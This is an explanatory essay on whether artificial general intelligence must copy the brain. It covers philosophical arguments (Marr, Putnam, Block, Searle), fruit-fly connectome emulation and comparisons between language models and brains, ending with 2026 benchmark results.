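# Must artificial general intelligence be an artificial brain, or can it arise in a network?

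## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Researchers disagree about what such a system would have to be like inside, and one long-standing view is that it would have to be an artificial brain. This view comes from the fact that humans are the only generally intelligent things available for study, which leaves the field with a sample of one, as the lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi observes in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026). Human intelligence comes with living neurons, a particular wiring and a single skull, but the sample doesn't show which of these matter for general intelligence.

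The claim that AGI must be an artificial brain combines three claims. The first is that general intelligence needs biological tissue, or something with the same chemistry. The second is that the system must be organised like a brain, whatever it is made of. The third is that the intelligent thing must be one system, as a brain is, and cannot be a group of systems that each fall short of general intelligence. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

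Some people want AI to copy the brain's design but not its material. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* describes how Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wants AI to have a brainlike architecture with separate modules, a short-term memory and a "configurator". The configurator coordinates the modules and runs through hypothetical actions before the system takes one. The design follows the brain's only in outline, and all of it is software.

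All three claims concern functional intelligence, the ability to solve problems and reach goals. It is judged by what a system does, regardless of what the system is made of or whether it has experiences, so a system could have a great deal of it without feeling anything.

### Levels of description

Disputes about material and design often go wrong because the two sides describe a machine at different levels. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three such levels in *Vision* (1982) and used a supermarket cash register to explain them.

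The top level describes what the register computes and why. It adds because addition fits what shoppers and shops expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not change if the goods are rung up in a different order, or split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr points out that these conditions together define addition, so they determine what the register has to do without specifying how it does it.

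The next level down is the procedure, which includes how the register writes its numbers. Thirty-seven can be written as 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals, but multiplication is much harder in Roman numerals than in the other two. With Arabic numerals, the usual procedure for addition is to add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. The lowest level is the physical parts. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's transistors, and Marr mentions a working computer that plays tic-tac-toe and is made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

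A claim about material belongs at Marr's bottom level, then, and a claim about design belongs mostly at the middle one. He thought the levels were coupled, but only loosely. Some procedures suit some hardware better than others. A brain has something like ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas in the conventional computers of Marr's day the number of connections was comparable to the number of gates. His explanation was that nerve fibres can grow individually and in three dimensions, while engineers had to lay wires more or less flat. If he was right, part of the brain's design is an answer to the question of what to do with cheap wiring, and an engineer who copies it onto a chip may be copying a solution to a problem the chip does not have. Marr also had a short answer to people who said that a computer could not do what a brain does because brains work in parallel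 and computers work one step at a time. Anything that a programmer writes in parallel form, a programmer can rewrite in serial form. (It may take much longer to run.)

Marr's three levels all describe one machine, so they help less with identifying the unit. For that, a level has to mean a scale, such as neuron or brain, individual ant or colony, single model or team of models. Even a brain looks like a group at the right scale. Global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness described in Scientific American, treats the brain as a set of modules that work mostly independently and compete, about every tenth of a second, to post a piece of information where all the others can use it. The computer scientist Allen Newell compared an early version of this arrangement to mathematicians around a blackboard.

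### Functionalism and multiple realisability

The best-known argument against the material claim comes from functionalism, the doctrine that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. On this account, pain is whatever state results from damage to the body and leads to worry, crying out and attempts at relief. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Hilary Putnam made the idea precise by borrowing the machine table from the theory of computation. A machine table lists the output and the next internal state for every combination of internal state and input.

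Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), has a small example, a machine that sells a Coke for ten cents. It has two states, and its whole table is four lines long:

| State | Coin | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dime | Gives a Coke | 1 |
| 1 | Nickel | Gives nothing | 2 |
| 2 | Nickel | Gives a Coke | 1 |
| 2 | Dime | Gives a Coke and a nickel | 1 |

The table doesn't specify what State 2 is physically, so it could be a raised lever or a charge in a circuit. Any device that follows the four lines is a machine of this kind. Putnam supposed that an organism has a far longer table, with probabilities in place of fixed moves, and that being in pain is a functional state of the whole organism in this sense.

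Putnam's opponents held that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. If so, Putnam argued, every creature that can feel pain, including mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials, must have a brain capable of that same state, and the state must never occur in a creature that cannot feel pain. Such a state might exist, but the brain-state theorists were making the same claim about every psychological state, so one counterexample would refute their theory. For example, the theory is false if mammals and octopuses can both be hungry but hunger has a different physical correlate in each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that someone could find such a case.

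The argument rests on multiple realisability, the thesis that physically different systems can carry out the same mental function. Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended it to every science above physics. Elffers (2019), in *Linguistics as a "special science"*, cites his example of monetary exchange, which can involve handing over strings of wampum (shell beads) or dollar bills, or signing a check. Each exchange is a physical event, but no single physical kind covers them all. A law about money restated in the vocabulary of physics would therefore become an open-ended list of shells, paper and ink. Fodor concluded that psychology can be about wholly physical events without its theories reducing to physical theories.

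None of this shows that silicon can support general intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* distinguishes realisation from realisability. If octopuses feel hunger or pain as mammals do, they would be an actual case of the same function realised in two kinds of nervous system, whereas the silicon androids in the philosophical literature are imagined possibilities. A silicon AGI is also only an imagined possibility until somebody builds one.

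Critics also dispute the actual cases, because when the material differs, the function often differs too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dilemma from Lawrence Shapiro. An aluminium corkscrew and a steel one are not two realisations of anything interesting, since they pull corks in the same way. But devices that work in thoroughly different ways share few causally relevant properties, and the laws that hold of both are "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice. Mark Couch makes a similar point about eyes. Octopus and primate eyes have different pigments, retinas and ways of focusing, so they respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. Putnam, by contrast, had cited octopus and mammal eyes as an example of evolution arriving twice at virtually the same structure. Brain injury also tends to change function, since patients usually perform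 worse than before when another region takes over a lost function. And animals may have more similar underlying mechanisms than Putnam assumed. John Bickle notes that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same molecular signalling pathway to turn short-term memories into lasting ones.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale attribute much of the disagreement to differences in the level of detail used to describe mental states and brain states. They say defenders of multiple realisability describe mental states coarsely, so that a hungry octopus and a hungry person are in the same state, but describe brain states finely, so that small anatomical differences count. Bechtel and Mundale think the supposed counterexamples to the brain-state theory disappear when both are described at the same level of detail. They meant to help that theory, but their point also gives defenders of machine intelligence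 a reply to Shapiro and Couch, because whether two systems have the same function depends on how finely one describes the function.

The definition of AGI is coarse. It requires a system to do the tasks people can do, but not to match their reaction times, their typical errors or the effects of a stroke. A machine could differ from a brain in all of these and still qualify. But as Shapiro pointed out, the more a machine's workings differ from a brain's, the less anyone can infer about the machine from what is true of brains, including how it learns and where it fails.

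### Block's nation and Searle's room

Block accepted that different materials can realise the same machine table, and thought this was the trouble with functionalism. He imagines a body like yours with a crowd of little men in its head. A card on the wall shows the current state, say G. One man's only job is to press a particular output button and change the card to M when the card shows G and a particular input light goes on. Every other line of your machine table has its own man. Block scales this up to the population of China, a billion people with two-way radios, who run an artificial body for an hour while satellites display the state card. Each citizen carries out one line of the table, whereas in popular retellings each plays the part of a neuron. The upshot is much the same, since the nation as a whole is functionally equivalent to you.

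Block doubts that that nation has any mental states, and especially that it has experiences. If it has no mental states, functionalism attributes minds to things that lack them. He answers the objection that the nation would think far too slowly by saying that people might one day meet intelligent beings whose conversation they could follow only in time-lapse film.

Putnam had tried to exclude such cases. His theory stated that nothing capable of feeling pain can divide into parts that each have the kind of organisation pain requires, a condition he included to rule out swarms of bees as single pain feelers. Block calls this ad hoc. He imagines tiny people in tiny spaceships who imitate the particles that make up carbon and oxygen, and a settler who eats and breathes the result until her body consists of it. Her synapses work as they always did, and Block thinks she would feel pain as before.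 Putnam's condition would be even harder to justify for problem solving, because it would deny ability to any group of able members, whatever the group managed to do.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argues that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. He imagines himself in a locked room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols to other symbols by their shapes, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and the symbols he returns are answers. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand it either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks.

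According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also contains the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and this system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word. His critics can say that the man now contains two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle finds this absurd, since the English one knows that the story is about hamburgers and the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But he infers that the system cannot understand Chinese because it is just a part of a man who does not. This leaves a gap in his argument, since a part can have properties that the whole lacks.

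Searle's own paper allows that a chemistry different from the brain's might produce understanding, as it might in Martians, and calls this an empirical question. This is more permissive than the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on *The Chinese Room Argument*, which gives his broader conclusion as the view that minds must result from biological processes. He is firmer that copying the brain's design would not be enough. He imagines the man in the room operating a system of water pipes with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes would reproduce the pattern of firing, but Searle argues that they would understand nothing.

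Someone could agree with Block about experience and with Searle about understanding and still expect AGI on silicon chips or in a network, because both philosophers assume that the system they describe performs as well as a person. Block's nation does whatever you would do, and Searle's room answers as well as a native speaker.

For the same reason, neither case is evidence that such a system could exist. Block guessed that a billion people might be enough. But in Putnam's definition, each line of the table covers a complete set of sensory inputs, and thirty nerve fibres that are either on or off allow 2³⁰ combinations, about 1.07 billion. With one citizen per line, a billion people would be too few to cover even one internal state of a creature with thirty sensory fibres. This doesn't affect Block's argument, which he says requires only the bare possibility of such a system, but a forecast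 of AGI requires much more than that.

### Adding up and new group ability

Ten cashiers serve ten times as many customers as one, but any of them could have totalled any of the bills, so the group just adds up its members' work. Block's nation is a different sort of group. Block stipulates that it can hold a conversation, although each citizen's part is only to match a signal to a button. Douglas Hofstadter's fictional ant colony is the same sort of group, since it talks although no ant can. People seriously make related claims about companies, which they describe as group agents with their own beliefs and goals, and about patchwork AGI, which is general ability that belongs to a network of AI agents, none of which is an AGI alone.

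Having its own level of description is weak evidence that a group has an ability its members lack. Marr held that complex systems are almost never a simple extrapolation from their parts. His example was gas in a bottle, whose temperature and pressure physicists describe without an equation for every particle. But a gas has these properties without being able to solve problems. Evidence of a new ability has to come from a comparison in which the group and its best member attempt the same task and only the group succeeds.

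The comparison between a group and its best member has to account for time. A million clerks working for one day do as much as one clerk working every day for about 2,700 years, so for an employer's purposes the one clerk cannot do the job. If the best member succeeds when given as many hours as the whole group used, the group was only adding up its members' work, though its speed may still have been useful.

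Breadth is harder to deal with. AGI has to cover the full range of tasks, and a group of specialists might do so even if each task is one that some member could do alone. The group's abilities would then be the sum of its members' abilities, but no member would have the full range, and something would have to send each task to the right specialist. That can be a hard problem in itself. Scientific American notes that finding the best division of tasks among different actors is NP-hard, which means it can take prohibitively long to solve. In AI systems that divide work among several expert networks, another network often does the routing and has to learn its job while the experts learn theirs. Each depends on the other, so the training can become circular. A group with every specialist it needs but poor routing would still fail at tasks that one of its members could do.

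## Copying a brain: the fruit fly emulations

Whole brain emulation is the most literal way to build an artificial brain. Researchers map the cells and connections of a particular brain, then write a computer model that reproduces its causal workings. A human emulation that performed as well as the original person would be an AGI running on silicon, so it would refute the claim that general intelligence needs living tissue. It would also show that the brain's design is sufficient for AGI, but not that it is necessary.

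Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches its target's outputs by any means, whereas an emulation matches them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

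The fruit fly is the most complex animal with both a complete wiring map and a running model of its brain. Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain, so most of the evidence on whether copying a brain works comes from flies.

### From tissue to wiring diagram

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Making one destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections with electron microscopes. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, ran seven microscopes over 13 months to image the central nervous system of one male fly, collecting 160 trillion image points, each eight nanometres across.

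Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images and marks the synapses, where one neuron passes signals to another. In the male fly, about four in five of the synapses it marked were real, and it found about four in five of the real ones. People must also correct the tracing by hand, joining fragments of the same cell and separating cells that the software has merged. Berg and colleagues estimate that this proofreading took 44 person-years. Even so, only 40% of the connections in the finished map have a proofread neuron at both ends, which is as good as or better than earlier maps. A "complete" connectome therefore contains essentially every neuron but is still missing some connections.

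A connection can excite or inhibit the receiving neuron, depending largely on the chemical transmitter that the sending neuron releases. Electron microscopes don't show this chemistry directly, so another program predicts the transmitter from how each synapse looks. The results go into a large table that lists the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, with a plus sign for excitation or a minus sign for inhibition. Simulating the brain's activity also requires rules for when a neuron fires.

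### A neuron in two equations

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, added about the simplest rules that a biologist would accept. They started from an earlier map of a female fly's brain and gave all 127,400 proofread neurons the same behaviour. Each is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which works like a leaking bucket that tips over when it is full. Two equations describe it:

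dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input acting on the neuron. Without input, v drifts back to rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. The input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When an upstream neuron fires, g jumps after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. The jump is 0.275 millivolts times the number of synapses between the two neurons, with a minus sign if the upstream neuron is inhibitory. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, drops back to −52 millivolts and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

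In the model, a single simultaneous burst must arrive through roughly 160 excitatory synapses to make a resting neuron fire. The gap between rest and threshold is 7 millivolts, which about 26 synapses could close if the membrane voltage rose by the full input. But the input fades faster than the membrane charges, so by the model's equations the voltage peaks at only about 16% of the input's initial jump. Most firing must therefore come from repeated or converging input.

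The synapse counts come from the fly that the microscopists imaged. The voltages and time constants come from earlier recordings and models of fly neurons. Shiu and colleagues assumed that the same values apply to every neuron, that each neuron is silent until stimulated, that each is purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, and that glutamate always inhibits, although in flies it can also excite. They left out hormones, the signalling molecules called neuropeptides, direct electrical contacts between cells, and learning. The only value they were free to adjust was the 0.275 millivolts, which they set so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove a particular feeding neuron at roughly 80% of its maximum.

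### From sugar to a feeding movement

That feeding neuron, MN9, is a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis towards it. To reproduce this, Shiu and colleagues sent random spikes into the sugar-sensing neurons at the proboscis tip and let the activity spread through the map. At ten spikes a second, 45 neurons responded, and at 200 a second, 455 did. The signal passed through several layers of intermediate neurons before reaching MN9. Sugar on one side of the head activated the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly, which fits how real flies curve the proboscis towards food.

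The researchers had tuned the model on this pathway, so its success there proves little by itself. A better test came from randomly shuffling the connection strengths while keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak ones. MN9 then responded in 1 simulation out of 100, compared with every simulation that used the real connectome.

The researchers then compared the model with living flies. In their largest experiment, they bred flies in which light switches on one chosen type of neuron, and tested 106 types. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would do nothing, 4 also made the fly lift it. The model was therefore 95% accurate, but guessing that none of the 106 types would have this effect would have been 87% accurate. The model was right on 91% of all 164 predictions that they could test, but the 84%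 it scored when this experiment is excluded is a better guide to its accuracy.

Some of the correct predictions were also surprising. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e helped attract flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though not enough to override strong sugar, whereas bitter-sensing neurons blocked feeding completely. Real flies behaved the same way. But this prediction depends on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory instead, neither the Ir94e neurons nor even the bitter-sensing neurons inhibited feeding in the model.

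The model's failures are just as informative, because the researchers could usually guess which omission caused them. In real flies, a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding, probably by silencing another inhibitory neuron that holds back the feeding circuit. In the model, every neuron starts silent, so Phantom has nothing to silence. Another type, Usnea, matters a great deal in living flies but not in the model. When the researchers disabled a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, but only in Usnea, the flies behaved as if Usnea were off. The connectome doesn't record neuropeptide signals.

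### Eon's fly and its body

Shiu later led engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate human brains. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced on 8 March that Eon had connected the brain model to a simulated body, and claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the result. He did not explain how the number was calculated. It matches the share of correct predictions in Shiu's paper. Most of those predictions were about whether activating a type of neuron moves the proboscis, and they did not cover how well a virtual fly walks or finds food.

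Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which followed two days later, explains how the parts fit together. The body is an existing model with 87 joints, built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds the program works out what the body is touching and activates the matching sensory neurons. It then runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds and reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two of them control turning, another controls forward speed, and MN9 controls feeding. Separate controllers, which engineers had trained to imitate walking flies, convert these commands into leg movements. In Eon's video the fly follows a taste trail, stops to clean virtual dust from its antennae, moves on and eats.

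The brain model therefore influences where the fly goes and when it stops, but other software controls how it walks. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons carrying signals down from the brain, and Eon uses only a handful. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each of those affects the body. The company describes the simulated fly's vision as somewhat "decorative", since it hardly affects what the fly does.

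Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, showed that a convincing walk is weak evidence that a fly's brain has been copied. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that her team attached a model of a roundworm's nervous system to a simulated fly body. They then used deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to link the worm's motor neurons to the fly's leg muscles, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thinks a random network might do as well in Eon's fly, and says nobody can tell because the company hasn't published the details. Shiu partly agreed. He told The Transmitter that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

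Brunton's result most weakens the evidence from walking, which comes from training. It weakens the evidence from the timing of feeding and grooming less, because Eon set the link by hand and the model had already passed tests without a body. The obvious control is to shuffle the wiring of the whole embodied fly, as Shiu and colleagues did for a single motor neuron, and see which behaviours disappear.

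### The male connectome and the games

Eon had difficulty partly because its map stopped at the neck. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) announced the final version of the male map, which appeared in Cell on 3 September. It has 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, and it is the first to join a fly's brain to its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, through an intact neck. A modeller can now trace a signal from the eye to the leg, which matters because much of the control of movement happens outside the brain. Another fly map, which Nature published in June 2026, shows local circuits throughout the nervous system combining to coordinate behaviour, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

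Within days, people were posting videos of the male connectome playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time with music. Others had it playing Doom, working in Minecraft or driving a robot. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, checked the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said it had overlearned a single song and failed on others, so it was hardly using what it saw. Other projects put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, or used training to adjust the connections themselves. In these cases, as Mineault puts it, "the connectome is beside the point", because a trained network can learn the game with almost any wiring underneath it.

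Mineault also explains why a better map doesn't solve the problem. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long it delays a signal or how the receiving cell responds electrically. Modellers have to guess these values, take them from other studies or fit them by training. The more values they fit, the less anyone can learn about the fly from the resulting behaviour. Mineault considers a working loop through an intact connectome an open research problem.

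### From worm to human

The table shows how far mapping has to go. Most of the figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The neuron counts for mouse and human come from *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by one of the same writers. The figure for the fly's image data assumes one byte per image point.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring imaged at the level of synapses | Image data for the whole |
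|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, in several animals | 4–12 terabytes |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 | Complete nervous system (male), complete brain (female) | About 160 terabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | 2–2.8 billion terabytes |

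Most neurons in the mouse and human samples still need proofreading. In the human sample, people have fully proofread 104 of about 16,000 cells.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the first worm connectome, in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report, which Asimov Press cites, put a mouse connectome at $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for proofreading, and up to 17 years of work. The Asimov Press essay estimates that $100 million and about five years would now be enough, with savings from a gel that swells tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve the wiring, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and better tracing software. Nobody has yet achieved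 the price this implies, about $1.40 per neuron. If it held for a human brain, which is a generous assumption, the map would cost about $120 billion.

Computing is less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a mouse brain in real time with simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, which one modern graphics processor (GPU) can supply. It also takes one or two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds, so the practical limits are memory and the speed of the links between chips. Applying their per-neuron figures to 86 billion neurons gives somewhere between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second for a human. (Some forecasters use estimates of the brain's computation as a yardstick for AGI even if nobody copies a brain.)

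In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 GPUs. According to Asimov Press, the run covered about five minutes of brain time and took about ten hours, which is 1/120th of real speed. The model was not a copy of any person's brain, because the team had no human connectome. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's head, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times too few.

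The Fudan model illustrates the main finding of Zanichelli and colleagues, that a lack of data holds models back more than a lack of computing power. The shortage is worst for recordings of living brains. Researchers can spend years imaging dead tissue, but they have to record a neuron's activity as it happens. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-cell detail. The best attempts reach about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish, half of the neurons in the worm, and about 1% in mice. To work out how wiring produces activity, researchers would need recordings and a wiring map from the same individual, but they rarely have both.

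### Markram's ten years

In July 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that researchers could build a human brain within ten years. In 2015 his group published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of a rat's cortex. Nobody had traced the wiring of that piece, so the group inferred most of it from statistical rules. The European Union had meanwhile made Markram's plan the basis of its Human Brain Project, which began in 2013. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested in an open letter about the project's aims and management, and Markram lost his leading role. The project ended in 2023, four years after his deadline, without a working model of a human brain.

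The Asimov Press essay predicts that the first human brain will run on a computer "likely in the next few decades", though its writer found the idea of emulation absurd in 2023. This forecast has better grounds than Markram's because it starts from two finished fly maps and a long fall in prices, and doesn't assume that statistical rules can replace tracing. But prices have fallen mostly for mapping, while recording lags behind. The forecast also gives no date by which it could be proved wrong.

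Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. If that means copying a real mouse's wiring, the plan looks unrealistic, since the map alone would take about five years even by the optimistic estimate above.

### Which details matter

The best argument for emulation is that it requires no theory of intelligence. Shiu and colleagues copied the wiring and stimulated the sugar neurons, and the feeding neuron fired, even though they never wrote a rule that sugar is good to eat. In Marr's terms, emulators reproduce the brain's procedure without needing to know what it computes or why. Even if people never understand general intelligence, they might still be able to copy a brain that has it.

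But copying a brain without understanding how it works still requires knowing which of its features to copy. Zanichelli and colleagues list some that an emulation may need to include, such as hormones, neuropeptides, the non-neuronal cells known as glia, and the rules by which synapses change. Some experts think that a faithful copy would have to reproduce individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues treat what an emulation must include as an open empirical question.

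The roundworm C. elegans is the best evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain. It has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its connectome since 1986. OpenWorm, an open-source project that set out in 2011 to model the whole animal, has a simulated worm that crawls but doesn't yet learn or follow smells as real worms do. When researchers stimulated neurons in living worms and measured the responses across more than 23,000 pairs of neurons, signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring, because neurons also communicate by releasing molecules outside their synapses.

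The fly results are better, but they may not carry over to humans. Mineault notes that fly brains vary little between individuals and that their wiring drives most of their behavior. Learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. Andregg concedes that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories. A human copy with the same limitation could not do the job of a new employee, even if it reproduced the original's reflexes well.

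The size of an error is also a poor guide to its effect, so a copy that is 95% right could behave almost like the original or like a different animal. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped* reports that about 0.5% of neurons in the female fly's brain have developmental wiring defects, and suggests that all complex brains have some. But male and female flies court and fight differently, even though fewer than 5% of their brain neurons are specific to one sex or differ in form between the sexes.

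Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting every kind of data from the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, so that modellers can find out which details a faithful emulation needs. The result would be a theory of neurons, which may be much easier to get than a theory of intelligence. It would also change the estimates above for humans, which assume simple neurons like the ones in Shiu's model. If the essential details turn out to be molecular, the data and computing needed would both grow by a factor that nobody can yet give.

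## Language models: general ability in a system not copied from a brain

People who emulate brains copy the wiring and expect the abilities to come with it. Language model developers instead choose a task, predicting the next piece of a text, and let training find connections that do it well, without using a map of a brain's wiring. If the result were general intelligence, the claim that AGI must follow the brain's design would be false, so the argument is mostly about how general these systems are and whether they still lack something that brains have.

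### What came from neuroscience

The basic unit of a language model did come from neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as simple logical devices that fire when enough of their inputs are active. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network of such units that learned by changing the strength of its connections. A unit in a modern network still computes something very similar:

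output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are signals from other units, the w's are the weights of the connections, b is an adjustable offset, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. An artificial unit is simpler than even the leaking-bucket neurons of the fly model, because it has no voltage that builds up over time and sends no spikes. Unlike the fly model's neurons, it can excite one neighbour while inhibiting another.

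The arrangement of the units is based much less on the brain. Nearly all language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier positions in the text to each vector, in proportions that depend on the content, and ordinary units process the result. The final layer gives a probability for every token that could come next.

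Training compares these probabilities with real text. The penalty at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 1.39 if p was a quarter and 0.69 if p was a half. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how the penalty L would change with each weight, and the program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

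w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the step size. Neuroscientists have found no mechanism in the brain that sends an exact error signal back through every connection like this. As far as anyone knows, a synapse changes with the activity of the two cells it joins and with chemical signals, such as dopamine, that reach many synapses at once. Some theorists think these could together approximate backpropagation. After this first stage, developers train the model on example conversations and reward it for solving problems whose answers a program can check.

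### A brain and a model compared

AI companies rarely publish training figures for their best models. Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model it released in July 2024, so that model is a convenient though dated comparison.

| | Human brain | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable connections | Roughly 100 trillion synapses | 405 billion weights |
| Language encountered while learning | Under 100 million words by age 13 | Over 15 trillion tokens |
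| Energy used while learning | About 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years | About 21.6 million kilowatt-hours |
| Change after training | Synapses go on changing | Weights stay fixed unless developers retrain |
| Body | Senses, muscles, pain and pleasure | None |

The energy figure for the brain assumes 20 watts. The figure for Llama multiplies the 30.84 million hours of GPU time that Meta reported by the chips' rated 700 watts, and leaves out cooling. By these figures, training the model took as much energy as about 6,000 brains use in their first twenty years. The comparison slightly favors the brain, because people can copy the model's weights as often as they like, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. It also ignores whatever energy evolution used to prepare the child's brain to learn.

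The gap in data is larger. The estimate for a child comes from the organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so Llama met over 100,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has. (The computation spent on training leading models has also grown for years, and forecasters have tried to compare it with the brain's.)

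A language model's memory differs from a person's in kind as well as in size. A model can retrieve what it computed at any earlier position in the current text, whereas human working memory usually holds three or four items and fades within seconds. But a conversation does not change the model's weights. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) count this lack of lasting episodic memory among the main differences between a language model and a person, along with the lack of a body in a particular place. Developers can help by giving a model notes to read at the start of a session, but people do not normally rely on notes in this way.

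### What the models can do in late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

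The second score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which does not favour any company's models. A harness is the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The jump suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was keeping track of what had already happened. It also means that a score measures a model together with its memory aids.

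METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This 50% time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) then put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what the tasks can measure reliably. However, a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work.

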